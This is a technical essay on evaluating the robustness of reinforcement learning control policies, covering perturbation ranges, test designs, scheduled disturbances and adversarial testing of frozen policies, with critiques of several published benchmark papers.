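If the code follows the paper, the worst-case score covers only hoppers whose torsos are 15 to 97 percent lighter than standard. It gives no lower bound on the return of the standard hopper or one carrying a load, so a policy could have the best worst-case score in a comparison and still fall over with the standard torso. The average also excludes standard and heavier torsos. It mostly describes very light hoppers, because six of ten evenly spaced masses from 0.1 to 3.0 are less than half the nominal value.

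The simplest remedy is to keep the set, report the nominal return next to it, and add a second set that extends to both sides of 3.53. Keeping the original set preserves comparison with published RRLS results. A range of 0.5 to 1.5 times nominal would run from about 1.8 to 5.3. The ranges for the hopper's thigh and the HalfCheetah's torso need similar care, because they extend only 2 and 10 percent above the nominal mass.

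### Reasons for choosing a range

Reusing perturbation settings from earlier papers guards against the suspicion that the evaluator chose settings that favor a new method. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) give this reason in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* for changing the hopper's torso mass and friction, as Pinto and colleagues had done for RARL. That precedent didn't cover their other task, a simulated arm called Reacher, where they changed the joint damping and gear ratio.

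Precedent is a weaker argument for the width of a range, because almost any width has a precedent. Chen and colleagues based their two combined tests on earlier work on real robots. The hopper test follows OmniH2O, a system for controlling humanoids, and varies part masses by less than 20 percent. The pushing-arm test follows a 2018 paper on domain randomization and varies the masses from 0.03 to 32 times normal. Following precedent can also repeat a mistake. Zouitine and colleagues based their mass and friction sets on those of M2TD3, so the hopper's odd torso range may be older than RRLS.

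**Measurements.** If there is a real robot, its variation is the best guide. The evaluator can weigh the parts and the heaviest expected load, measure the torque of several motors of the same type, and log the delay between command and movement. Chen and colleagues took some of these measurements on their two-armed robot and found a delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians. Both values fall on the second of the four test levels, so the first level is milder than the hardware and the last two are harsher. A worst-case score over measured ranges has a practical meaning that a score over a round number like plus or minus 40 percent lacks. Most benchmark tasks, including HalfCheetah, have no physical robot to measure.

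**Steps outward from the training range.** The evaluator tests values slightly outside the range that a method could meet in training. For the Unitree G1 humanoid, Chen and colleagues' reference training range covers part masses of 0.7 to 1.3 times normal, friction of 0.2 to 1.1 and delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds. Their test extends to 1.5 times normal mass, a friction of 0.1 and a delay of 80 milliseconds. This approach measures extrapolation directly, but the result depends on the training range, which may be arbitrary. The humanoid test goes beyond the mass range only on the heavy side, whereas the paper's drawer-opening test uses both a lighter and a heavier cabinet.

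### Inside and outside the training range

Kim and Sreenath built this distinction into their main experiment. They changed the mass, inertia, friction and motor torque of a two-legged walker one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values in steps of 0.1, with five training seeds per setting. They counted 0.8 to 1.2 as inside the training support (the range of values that training could include) and the rest as outside.

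Inside the range, RAPO's return was close to plain PPO's. Outside it, PPO's return collapsed, domain randomization's declined more slowly, and RAPO's fell only a little. Averaging all eleven values would have obscured this difference, since five of them lie inside the range, where RAPO and PPO hardly differ.

The boundary fits some methods better than others because their training ranges differ. Plain PPO was trained only at 1.0. Chen and colleagues trained their SAC version of domain randomization on 0.9 to 1.1 for the main locomotion tasks, so three of their four test levels fall outside its training range.

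Kim and Sreenath found that returns dropped even inside the training range, near its edges. Outside the range, RAPO sometimes did better with inertia at 0.5 times normal than at 0.6, so a sweep that tests only the two ends could miss the worst point.

### When the range is too mild

If every method passes, the remaining differences are mostly noise. Testing a wide range doesn't prevent this, because the parameter may have stopped affecting performance. In Kim and Sreenath's sweep, raising the walker's friction above its normal value changed nothing, because extra grip has no effect once the foot doesn't slip. Half of their ten altered friction settings, including three of the six outside the training range, therefore repeated the nominal test. Those settings would raise a method's average without measuring its robustness.

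Some robots are inherently insensitive to perturbations. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah is so well balanced that it doesn't need pessimistic training to handle changes in mass and friction. Even with torso masses as low as 2 percent of normal, domain randomization's worst-case score on HalfCheetah was slightly, but not significantly, higher than M2TD3's. A researcher who tested only on HalfCheetah could easily conclude that training for the worst case isn't worth the effort.

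Harsher tests don't always separate methods better. In Chen and colleagues' main grid, the average lead of robust methods over standard ones shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the harshest, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. One likely reason is that all the scores were falling, which left less room for a lead. Another is that part of the lead at the mildest level may come from a stronger base algorithm or longer training, and would also appear in the nominal environment. Readers need the nominal scores and the scores at each level to tell these explanations apart.

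### When the range is too severe

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into the opposite problem in *GEM*. Their method, GEM, learns from recorded data and chooses the best of many candidate actions. To test its robustness, they scaled the robots' body masses without retraining. On AntMaze, where an ant must walk through a maze and is rewarded only for reaching the goal, every method tested scored near zero, including plain imitation of the recorded data. GEM had averaged 66 out of 100 on these mazes in the ordinary benchmark.

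Wang and colleagues call the test uninformative rather than a failure of the algorithms. This seems right, but they don't establish what went wrong. The altered ant may have been physically unable to finish the maze, or a better policy might have managed it. The test code could also have been faulty. The reward can't distinguish between these explanations, because an ant that falls at the first step scores the same as one that stops just short of the goal.

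The nominal setting is a useful control here. If the score is near zero there as well, the changed masses are not the cause. A low nominal score also leaves little room for a perturbation to reduce it. In another set of runs in the same paper, GEM scored only 1 and 5 on the two largest mazes with no change in mass.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) illustrate the general problem with a narrow bridge in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*. If an adversary scrambles a robot's controls while it is on the bridge, crossing becomes virtually impossible, however long the robot trains. That is acceptable if there is another route, because a robust policy should learn to take it. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, the perturbation must be weak enough that the robot can still cross.

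Their solution is to limit an attack by what remains achievable under it. Let N be the best possible expected return in the nominal environment, and W the best possible under the strongest attack allowed. An attack preserves a share α of the reward if

best possible return under the attack ≥ W + α · (N − W)

Each "best possible" refers to a policy optimal for those conditions, not to the policy under attack. With N = 3,000, W = 200 and α = 0.5, a well-adapted policy must still be able to reach 1,600 under the attack. Every allowed attack qualifies at α = 0, while at α = 1 an attack qualifies only if it doesn't reduce what a well-adapted policy can achieve. Schott and colleagues apply the condition at every state and action, so an attack can be strong on open ground and weak on the bridge.

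They train against these attacks, and intermediate values of α gave policies that handled a wide range of attack strengths and still did well under normal conditions. In practice they rely on a learned estimate of the achievable return, so the guarantee is only approximate. For a test with static perturbations, an evaluator can estimate the achievable return more directly by training a policy for the condition being tested.

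### A pilot sweep

A small trial run can find most of these problems before the main comparison:

1. Run a known policy through the perturbation code with every multiple set to 1. Its return should match the return in the untouched environment.
2. Change one parameter at a time, in equal ratios, from well below to well above the nominal value. Use at least a plain policy and one trained with domain randomization, with a few training seeds each.
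3. Plot the return against the multiple. Cut stretches where the curve is flat because the parameter has stopped mattering, and add values around any dip in the middle.
4. At each end of the proposed range, train a specialist, which is a policy that trains only under that one condition and doesn't need to work anywhere else. If several parameters change together, do this at the corners of the set, where every parameter is at one of its limits.
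5. Move the limits inward where the specialists fail, and record the conditions removed.
6. Fix the ranges and publish them before running the methods under comparison.

Suppose a robust policy returns 400 at the lowest friction. If a specialist gets 2,500 there, the robust policy has a lot of room to improve, but if the specialist gets 450, the floor is probably too slippery. In Tanabe and colleagues' experiments, M2TD3 had a worst-case return of 533 on the hopper, which is ambiguous in the same way without a specialist's score.

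A specialist that does well proves that the condition is solvable, but one that does badly may only have had an unlucky seed or too little training. After a poor result, it is worth training with several seeds and trying again from a good nominal policy. If those attempts also fail, it is more accurate to report that no specialist succeeded than to call the condition impossible. A specialist's return is a reference point that a single robust policy may be unable to match in every condition, because the robust policy has to infer which condition it is in and the specialist does not.

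For step 5, the evaluator needs a cut-off. Schott and colleagues' inequality can supply one if the return of a random policy replaces W, which depends on the strongest perturbation allowed, a limit the evaluator has not yet settled. For the hopper, Chen and colleagues use reference returns of about −20 for a random policy and 3,234 for an expert. With these values and α = 0.5, a specialist would have to reach a return of about 1,607 for the condition to stay in the set. The value of α is a judgement, and the study should state it. If the real robot may well meet a condition that fails the cut-off, that condition belongs in a separate list of known hazards, because dropping it would make the robot look safer than it is.

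This takes a moderate amount of compute. Three parameters give eight corners, so training with three seeds at each corner takes 24 runs. Zouitine and colleagues used 50 runs per task to compare five methods with ten seeds each.

The specialists' returns are also useful for scoring. Chen and colleagues measure every condition of a task against the same two reference returns, so a low score under strong gravity may reflect a bad policy or simply a harder world. Lyu and colleagues instead provide a random and an expert return for each altered task and compute

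score = 100 · (policy's return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A score of 60 then means the agent is 60 percent of the way from random to expert performance under the same physics. The formula is unreliable when the expert is barely better than random, because a tiny denominator turns noise into large scores. Step 5 should already have removed those conditions.

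## Testing on a fixed set of perturbed environments

Once the ranges are set, the evaluator can list the test conditions and run every policy under each one. In a fixed protocol, the list does not depend on how any policy performs, so the test is easy to repeat and check. However, it can only find failures that occur under the listed conditions.

### Running the test

The procedure has four steps:

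1. Freeze the policy, along with anything inside it that adapts.
2. List the conditions, including the nominal environment, and save the list.
3. Run several episodes of every policy in every condition, using the same evaluation seeds for all policies.
4. Store the return of every episode with its condition, training seed and evaluation seed.

Freezing a policy requires switching off the learning algorithm and also fixing the running averages that many implementations use to rescale observations, which otherwise keep updating during the test. The evaluator also has to choose which checkpoint, or saved version of the policy, to test. Chen and colleagues use the final checkpoint, except for one method that has its own rule for picking its best checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint that scores best on the perturbed conditions would leak information about the test into training.

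With shared evaluation seeds, episode 7 of a condition has the same starting pose and the same random draws for every policy. This makes differences between policies easier to measure. For the returns A and B of two policies,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

Suppose each policy's return has a standard deviation of 400 across episodes. With unrelated seeds, the difference between two policies' returns has a standard deviation of 566. If shared seeds produce a correlation of 0.5, that standard deviation falls to 400, and half as many episodes give the same precision. The benefit is probably small when the seed only alters the starting pose, because two different gaits soon diverge. It should be larger when the seed sets the torso mass or the direction of a shove.

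Each episode needs its own random seed. If all episodes draw from a single stream of random numbers, a policy that falls early uses fewer numbers, and its later episodes no longer match those of the other policies.

The number of episodes per condition varies a lot. Zouitine and colleagues ran five for each trained policy, and Chen and colleagues ran 20, or 128 in Isaac Lab, which can simulate thousands of robots in parallel. With a standard deviation of 400, the standard error of the mean is about 179 after five episodes and 89 after 20. Running more episodes doesn't show whether another training run would produce a similar policy, so the test also needs several training seeds.

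Storing every return takes little space and lets readers check the results later. Kim and Sreenath say they based their quadrotor crash rates on 20 flights, but two of the rates are 12 and 16 percent, and with 20 flights every rate must be a multiple of 5 percent. Perhaps they flew each of several trained policies 20 times. The number of flights affects how to interpret the zero crashes of their own method, RAPO. At 95 percent confidence, zero crashes in 20 flights is compatible with a true crash rate of up to 14 percent, and zero crashes in 100 flights with a rate of up to 3 percent.

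### Four ways to fill the list

The main designs differ greatly in how many conditions they test. The table gives these counts when each parameter takes ten values, including the nominal one. The sample size of 300 is only an example.

| Design | Three parameters | Six parameters | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Low returns between grid points |
| One-factor sweeps | 28 | 55 | Failures that need two or more changes together |
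| Random sample | 300 | 300 | Failures confined to a small part of the set |
| One combined test | 1 | 1 | Which change caused the failure |

### The full grid

A full grid contains every combination of the chosen values. RRLS's ready-made lists for three parameters are grids of this kind, with 1,000 environments each. Zouitine and colleagues used ten training seeds, so for one method on one robot the test takes

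1,000 environments × 5 episodes × 10 training seeds = 50,000 episodes

An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so testing one method on one robot could take up to 50 million steps, the same as its ten training runs of 5 million steps each. Testing all five methods on all five robots in the paper could take up to 1.25 billion steps.

Testing on a fixed set of perturbed environments takes less computation than it might seem. A test step requires less than a training step because there are no networks to update, and an episode ends early if the hopper falls. Zouitine and colleagues ran all their experiments on one desktop computer with a single graphics card.

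Each additional parameter multiplies the number of environments by ten. Testing the million-environment grid over the ant's six force components could take 50 billion steps, as many as 10,000 training runs take. Using three values per component would reduce the grid to 729 environments, and testing only the upper and lower limits would leave 64.

Even ten values leave wide gaps. If they are evenly spaced and include both ends of the range, the hopper is tested at friction values of 0.1, 0.42, 0.74, 1.07 and so on up to 3.0, but not on the slippery floors between 0.1 and 0.42. The grid also omits the nominal friction of 1.0, which is one reason to add the nominal environment separately.

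Gaps between the tested values do no harm if the return rises steadily with friction, because the worst case is then the lowest friction in the range. They matter when the return dips in the middle, as RAPO's sometimes did on the walker with inertia at 0.6 times normal. A grid that went straight from 0.5 to 0.7 would have missed that dip. Kim and Sreenath raise the same problem for training, where the worst dynamics may lie between the models that a robust method samples.

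An evaluator can check whether the grid is fine enough by testing on a second grid at the midpoints of the first, which for three parameters adds 729 environments. If the lowest return on the second grid is clearly below the lowest on the original, the spacing is too wide. Every policy has to be tested at the same midpoints, because adding points only where a particular policy did badly turns the test into a search against that policy, which is an adversarial protocol.

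### One factor at a time

A one-factor sweep changes a single parameter and keeps the others at their nominal values. Kim and Sreenath's walker test sweeps four parameters over 11 values each, which makes 41 distinct conditions because the sweeps share the nominal one. A full grid over the same values would have 14,641. Each sweep also gives an easy-to-read curve of return against one physical quantity.

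Testing fewer conditions leaves room for more episodes in each. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of SAC that earns extra reward for predictable movement. It multiplies the robots' body masses by six factors from 0.25 to 1.75. With 20 training runs per method and 30 episodes per run at each mass, this comes to 3,600 episodes per method and task. That is about 7 percent of the RRLS total, even though each condition gets twelve times as many episodes. Averaged over eight tasks, the method did better than the alternatives when the mass changed slightly. This is fairly precise evidence about mass, but it doesn't show how the policies handle a slippery floor.

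The main weakness of one-factor sweeps is that they never combine changes. To leave the ground, a hopper needs enough strength for its weight. Despite its name, Chen and colleagues' main grid consists of one-factor sweeps, which go down to 0.6 times normal motor strength and up to 1.4 times normal gravity. Separately, these changes leave 60 and 71 percent of the normal strength-to-weight ratio, but together they would leave 43 percent. A hopper could therefore pass every condition in the grid and still fail when both quantities change at once, even within their tested ranges.

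Sweeps that vary one parameter at a time are easy to over-interpret because they don't test combinations of changes. Kim and Sreenath estimated RAPO's performance over a dense range of values for each of the walker's four parameters, keeping the other three at normal. Their plots cover only four lines through the parameter space, so they don't establish the paper's conclusion that RAPO covers the entire space without blind spots. The estimates also come from the critic, a network trained alongside the policy, rather than from complete test episodes.

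A compromise is to vary two parameters at a time, as Pinto and colleagues did with mass and friction. In Chen and colleagues' main grid, each of the three locomotion robots has eight altered values each for gravity, body shape and motor strength, changed one at a time, which gives 24 altered conditions per robot. Adding every combination of two changes would bring the total to 217 per robot, including the nominal condition, compared with 729 for a full grid. This would still miss failures that occur only when all three parameters change.

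### Random samples

Random sampling draws complete combinations of parameters from the uncertainty set. The evaluator chooses the number of draws, and adding parameters doesn't increase it.

The drawback is that a random sample can easily miss a rare failure. If a policy fails on a fraction f of the distribution, the probability that N independent draws all miss the failure is

(1 − f)^N

If a failure affects 1 percent of the distribution, 100 draws miss it 37 percent of the time and 300 draws miss it 5 percent of the time. As a rule of thumb, a 95 percent chance of finding a failure that affects a fraction f of the distribution requires about 3/f draws.

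Suppose a policy fails only when three parameters are all in the lowest tenth of their ranges. This corner makes up 0.1 percent of the parameter space, so 1,000 uniform random draws miss it more than a third of the time. A grid of 1,000 environments that includes the limits of each range always tests it. With six parameters, the corner is a millionth of the space, and 1,000 random draws will almost certainly miss it.

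Random sampling does better when only one parameter matters. A thousand draws test a thousand different frictions, whereas the grid has only ten. If a gait fails in a narrow band of friction between two grid values, random draws will probably find it. Random draws also suit estimating the average return over a stated distribution, because the sample mean estimates it directly. For a moderate number of parameters, a sensible list might combine a few hundred random draws with all the corners.

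The distribution of perturbations matters as well as their range. If a mass is drawn uniformly from 0.25 to 4 times its normal value, the part is heavier than normal 80 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues use log-uniform draws in their combined tests, which make halving and doubling equally likely. Whatever the distribution, the evaluator should save the draws and reuse them for every policy, because otherwise one method may be tested on easier robots.

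### Several changes at once

Chen and colleagues' two combined tests, which they call compound shifts, are the most detailed published example of this design in the recent suites. The table lists what changes, with ranges for masses, friction, damping and motor strength given as multiples of the nominal value.

| | Hopper | Pusher arm |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Body parts, 0.81 to 1.17 | Arm parts, 0.03 to 32; pushed object, 0.11 to 3.8 |
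| Friction or damping | Friction, 0.38 to 1.06 | Joint damping, 0.02 to 1,800 |
| Motor strength | 0.84 to 1.14 | 0.18 to 5.7 |
| Pushes | 119 newtons on the torso, for 10 of every 625 steps | None |
| Noise | On the motor commands | On the sensors |
| Timing | Commands arrive one or two steps late | Control steps vary in length |
| Goal | Unchanged | 0.25 metres away from its usual place |

They tested two methods, ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL, which they describe as their strongest online and offline robust methods. On both the hopper and the Pusher, changed dynamics lowered scores more than any other single perturbation. Delay had the second-largest effect on the hopper. On the Pusher, the displaced goal was second and lowered the score by about a quarter. With all perturbations combined, both methods fell below half of their nominal scores.

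For the hopper, that last result is less informative than it seems, because delay alone had already removed about two-thirds of the score. Even if the perturbations didn't interact, we would expect the combination to lower the score more than any one of them alone, as it did. A better test is to compare the combined score with the score predicted from the separate results. For example, if delay leaves a third of the score and changed dynamics leave 30 percent, the two together should leave about 10 percent, provided each removes the same share of whatever score remains. A much lower combined score would suggest that they make each other worse.

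The ranking of sources also depends on how many changes each one includes and how large they are. On the hopper, "dynamics" covers friction, mass, motor strength and pushes, while "latency" is a single delay. On the Pusher, "dynamics" includes joint damping at up to 1,800 times normal, which may leave the arm barely able to move. These particular changes in dynamics did the most damage in the test, but narrower ranges might have produced a different order.

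Chen and colleagues see the combined scores as a sign that current algorithms cope poorly with several disruptions at once. That may well be true, but both methods in the combined tests were designed to resist corrupted observations. They did not include DR-SAC (SAC with domain randomization), which was the best online method under changed dynamics when they tested each disruption separately.

The combined tests also cover only about 20 random combinations of physical parameter values, because most of the parameters take new values in each episode and every policy is evaluated on the same 20 seeds. A failure that affects 5 percent of combinations has a 36 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of 20. The scores are therefore better evidence of typical performance than of worst-case performance.

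Kim and Sreenath's harder quadrotor test combines a payload, a cable and random forces at a single extreme setting, so it doesn't show which of them made plain PPO fail. Testing each change separately would have added only three conditions.

Records of combined tests also need to include the order of the perturbations and the random seed for each one. In the hopper test, the noise enters before the simulator limits the motor command, so it can't push a motor already at full power past its maximum, as it could if it entered after the limit. RobustRLlib gives every perturbation its own stream of random numbers, so adding sensor noise to a test shouldn't change the masses drawn.

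### Changes on a schedule

All the designs so far can use static perturbations, but some real disturbances begin or grow while the robot is moving. A fixed protocol can include these disturbances if the evaluator sets their schedule in advance. For example, the motors would weaken at the same rate whether the hopper is moving steadily or about to fall.

RobustRLlib has three perturbation tests for the hopper. The first shoves it with a force of 60 newtons every 250 steps. The second gradually weakens its motors to 80 percent of their normal strength over 1,000 steps. The third varies motor strength sinusoidally between 80 and 120 percent, with one cycle every 500 steps, or four seconds.

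The ramp is milder than a motor stuck at 80 percent from the start, because motor strength averages 90 percent over a full episode and reaches 80 percent only at the end. If a hopper falls after 300 steps, its motors never drop below 94 percent. The same schedule can therefore expose two policies to quite different dynamics, so episode length should be reported with the return.

The evaluator can check whether the variation itself causes failures by comparing the sinusoid with static tests at 80 and 120 percent, which are both in RobustRLlib's main grid. If a policy succeeds at both static settings but falls under the sinusoid, the changing strength is probably the cause. But a four-second cycle is slow compared with a hop, and a faster one could give a different result.

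The timing of pushes raises a similar problem, because a push in mid-air has a different effect from one during landing. If a gait repeats in sync with the 250-step push schedule, every push arrives at the same point in the hop, and a policy may look robust or fragile by luck. In the combined hopper test, Chen and colleagues start the push cycle at a random point in each episode, which avoids this.

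*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) tests a wider range of schedules, which it confusingly calls "fixed adversaries". These schedules don't respond to the policy, so they belong to a fixed protocol. Each 1,000-step episode starts with parameters drawn uniformly from the uncertainty set. The parameters then change according to a random, cosine, linear, exponential or logarithmic rule.

The main methods in that paper train with parameters that can change only slightly at each step. Even without access to the parameter values, they beat every baseline in all environments under the cosine, exponential and logarithmic schedules, and in four of five cases under the random and linear ones. The random schedule is the hardest test of whether this advantage carries over to unfamiliar changes, because its steps can be 100 times larger than those in training. Success on the smoother schedules may owe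 more to their similarity to training.

Other schedules within the same limits may be harder than any of these. A cosine schedule tests only one pattern of rising and falling, so a policy that handles it may still fail if the floor becomes slippery just as a foot lands.

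## Testing against an adversary

In an adversarial protocol, a search or learning algorithm picks perturbations that lower the return of the policy under test. Unlike a friction schedule fixed in advance, an adversary can time a change in friction to the moment a hopper's foot lands. Evaluators search for the worst constant parameter values, reuse the adversary that a robust method produced during its own training, or freeze the policy and train a new adversary against it. All three methods can produce a result called "worst-case performance", but the results measure different things.

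### Searching for the worst constant parameters

Under static perturbations, a frozen policy's expected return depends on a few numbers, such as friction and torso mass, so finding the worst case is an ordinary minimization problem. A simple search starts with a coarse grid and picks the roughly five environments with the lowest returns. It then tries random values near each one, moves to any that give a lower return, and repeats until it has used a set number of episodes. Starting from several low points, as M2TD3 does during training, makes the search less likely to get stuck in a local minimum.

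The search can also test values between those listed in a grid. It produces a specific robot on a specific floor, which anyone can rebuild and inspect.

The evaluator should rerun the worst environment found in the search with new random seeds before reporting the policy's return there, because the lowest of several hundred noisy averages is usually low partly by chance. Two policies will normally have different worst environments, so a fair comparison searches separately for each policy, using the same number of episodes.

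### Playing a policy against its training partner

RARL and NR-MDP train a policy and an adversary together, so testing the policy against that adversary after training takes almost no extra compute. Zouitine and colleagues ran this test in RRLS, with ten episodes per policy. The table shows the raw returns from this test next to the worst-case scores from the static grid, which are scaled so that plain TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

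| Robot | RARL, own adversary | NR-MDP, own adversary | RARL, static worst case | NR-MDP, static worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,900 | 5,580 | 0.44 | −0.25 |
| HalfCheetah | −74 | 10,990 | 0.13 | −0.10 |
| Hopper | 1,040 | 3,140 | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| Humanoid | 98,400 | 93,700 | 0.44 | −2.22 |
| Walker | 3,450 | 5,170 | 0.12 | −0.04 |

NR-MDP has a higher return than RARL on four of the five robots when each method is tested against its own adversary. On the static grid, RARL has the higher worst-case score on all five, although on the humanoid the gap is smaller than RARL's spread across seeds.

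Zouitine and colleagues warn that comparing NR-MDP and RARL using each method's own adversary does not show that either algorithm dominates, because the two trained on different uncertainty sets. NR-MDP's adversary can only mix its own commands into the motor signal, while RARL's changes the dynamics.

Scores against training adversaries would be hard to compare even if every adversary could apply the same set of disturbances, because the scores also depend on how well each adversary learned. If a programming error stopped an adversary from learning, the policy paired with it would face nearly harmless disturbances in both training and testing, and would probably get the best score in the table. A policy may also have learned to counter the particular disturbances its own adversary tends to produce. The score is still useful for diagnosing a single training run. If a policy gets a return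 of 3,000 against its training adversary and 800 against a newly trained one that can apply the same disturbances, its robustness was largely specific to the training adversary.

### Training a new adversary against a frozen policy

An adversary trained from scratch against a frozen policy is called a best-response adversary. Once the policy is frozen, it behaves like part of the environment. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), which studies disturbed actions, explains that finding the best adversary is then equivalent to solving another Markov decision process. Any standard learner, such as TD3 or PPO, can do this.

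The procedure is as follows:

1. **Freeze the policy.** Decide whether it samples its actions or always takes the most likely one, and keep to that choice.
2. **Set the action bounds.** State which parameters or forces the adversary controls, their limits, their starting values and the largest change per step. Use the same bounds for every policy, and check that a specialist can still do the task within them.
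3. **Choose the inputs.** Give the adversary the state of the robot and the current parameter values. If it moves after the policy, include the policy's action. If the policy has a memory, the adversary needs one too.
4. **Set the reward.** The adversary earns −r whenever the policy earns r.
5. **Train for a fixed budget.** Test the adversary at regular intervals and save the version that gives the policy its lowest return.
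6. **Apply a stopping rule.** Stop at the end of the budget if the lowest return has hardly changed over, say, the last fifth of training. If it is still falling, extend the budget for every policy.
7. **Restart.** Repeat steps 5 and 6 from several random initializations, such as five.
8. **Retest.** Run the strongest adversary on new episodes and report the mean return.

The discount factor in step 5 needs some thought because, at the common value of 0.99, a reward 500 steps in the future counts for less than 1 percent of an immediate one. Training therefore gives the adversary little reward for actions that lead to a fall late in the episode, even though the test counts every step equally.

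Testing against one adversary takes a moderate amount of compute. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, by the same five researchers who built RRLS, used 5 million steps per adversary. Evaluating one policy on RRLS's 1,000-environment grid takes about as many simulator steps, but each step of adversary training takes more compute. Five restarts would bring the total to 25 million steps per policy.

### The UACER and RACER tests

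Two recent papers from one research group use frozen-policy tests with forces as the perturbation. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that replaces the usual two critics with five and combines their estimates. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced RACER, which weakens the training adversary when the robot is close to losing control and penalizes disagreement between the critics.

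Both methods extend QARL, a version of RARL in which the adversary gradually becomes more rational during training. The other robust baselines were RARL; CAT, which increases the adversary's strength on a hand-designed schedule; and MixedNE-LD, which adds noise to the learning updates to escape local optima. In both papers, the test adversary pushes on the body with a force of up to 1.0 for the legged robots and 0.005 for the pole on a cart. The table gives the mean return over five training seeds and the reported spread.

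| Task | RARL | MixedNE-LD | CAT | QARL | UACER | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 | 233 ± 42 | 229 ± 24 | 254 ± 47 | 342 ± 8 | 300 ± 47 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 ± 52 | 227 ± 54 | 193 ± 14 | 293 ± 42 | 313 ± 30 | 310 ± 27 |
| Cartpole-Swingup Sparse | 107 ± 183 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 111 ± 189 | 335 ± 7 | not tested |
| Hopper-Hop | 14 ± 16 | 15 ± 14 | 10 ± 10 | 9 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 | not tested |
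| Hopper-Stand | 153 ± 112 | 135 ± 215 | 144 ± 71 | 145 ± 196 | not tested | 190 ± 191 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 238 ± 180 | 301 ± 21 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | not tested | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

The UACER and RACER papers report identical baseline numbers for Walker-Run and Cheetah-Run, but the UACER paper labels the spread a standard error and the RACER paper labels it a standard deviation. It must be a standard deviation, because the third row has a mean of 107 and a spread of 183. These tasks have no negative rewards, and the standard error of non-negative returns can't exceed their mean.

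With that reading, UACER's lead on Walker-Run and Hopper-Hop is clear. RACER's lead over RARL is only about 1.4 standard errors on Walker-Run and well within the noise on Hopper-Stand. UACER also has a higher mean than RACER on both shared tasks, though the RACER paper doesn't include UACER as a baseline.

Some rows are weak evidence about robustness. MixedNE-LD earned almost no reward at any point in training on Cartpole-Swingup Sparse, so its zero reflects a failure to learn the task. On Cartpole-Balance, three methods are within 3 points of the maximum return of 500, so an adversary limited to a force of 0.005 apparently cannot disturb a competent policy.

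The adversaries are also hard to reconstruct. Neither paper gives a training budget or a number of restarts for the final test. Wu and colleagues describe the UACER test in one place as training a dedicated adversary and in another as continuing to train one. If they continued from each method's own training partner, the methods faced opponents with different prior training. According to the RACER paper, only the training adversaries of CAT and MixedNE-LD act through the robot's motors. If the test adversaries kept that arrangement, those two methods were tested against a different kind of attack from the rest.

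### Standard policies can face an adversary too

The UACER paper omits plain SAC from this comparison because SAC has no adversarial component. The RACER paper includes SAC, but with scores from episodes without an adversary. On Walker-Run, SAC's score of 261 without an adversary therefore appears directly above RARL's 258 under attack. These numbers don't show whether adversarial training helped.

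The eight steps above work on any frozen policy, so they can be applied to SAC even though it trains without an adversary. Pinto and colleagues trained new adversaries against their plain TRPO policies in 2017, and *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* does the same for plain TD3 and domain randomization.

An adversary can also test policies that aren't neural networks. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated prostate cancer treatment, with a policy deciding each month whether to give the drug. The return is the number of months before the tumour progresses, up to 65. They compared learned policies with two fixed rules, continuous treatment and AT50, which pauses the drug when a blood marker falls to half its starting level and resumes it when the marker returns to that starting level. They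 trained a new adversary against each rule.

Each month, before the policy acts, the adversary chooses among 32 versions of the disease model, using the latest blood reading, the previous treatment decision, the time and its own previous choice. Xie and colleagues trained it for 2,000 PPO updates and averaged the final score over 32 repetitions. Under normal conditions, AT50 lasted 29.6 months and continuous treatment 15.8. When the adversary controlled the disease model in every month, AT50 fell to 11.7 months and continuous treatment to 12.7, reversing their order. Excluding these fixed rules from the test because they had no training partner would have hidden the reversal.

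### Why the score is an upper estimate

Let ν be an adversary and J(π, ν) the expected return of policy π against it. For any adversary ν̂ that training happens to produce,

J(π, ν̂) ≥ min over ν of J(π, ν)

A trained adversary may find the true worst case, which is the lowest return that any adversary with the same powers could cause, or it may settle on a weaker attack. The measured score is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case return, apart from sampling noise. Xie and colleagues say this explicitly about their own results, and more papers should do the same.

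A policy's return can be much lower under a learned attack than under random perturbation. The clearest numbers come from attacks on observations, in which an adversary slightly falsifies what the policy sees but leaves the physics unchanged. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a PPO hopper had a return of 3,081 without perturbation, 2,923 under random falsification, and 79 under the strongest learned attack. A hopper trained with SA, a method for resisting such attacks, scored 2,835 under random falsification and 1,286 under its strongest attack. Plain PPO therefore ranked slightly above the defended policy under random falsification but far below it under the strongest attacks.

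When an adversary misses the true worst case, the ranking of policies can change, because some policies are harder for a given learner to attack. Those policies gain an advantage that may have nothing to do with robustness. An error of the same size for every policy would leave the ranking unchanged.

### Checking that the adversary is strong enough

The simplest way to check whether an adversary has trained for long enough is to double its training steps and see whether the policy's return falls further. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* plots the policy's return while the adversary trains. The return dropped quickly and then levelled off on all five robots, with more variation on the humanoid. This is good evidence that training did not stop too early, but the adversary could still be stuck in a local optimum, which would also produce a flat curve.

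Restarting an adversary's training from a new initialization can get it out of such a trap. Xie and colleagues trained three policies with the same method and different seeds. Under normal conditions, all three lasted between 50.3 and 50.4 months. Against the most powerful adversary, they lasted 14.9, 16.0 and 21.5 months. Either the third policy was more robust, or its adversary learned badly. Training several adversaries against each policy would help to separate these explanations.

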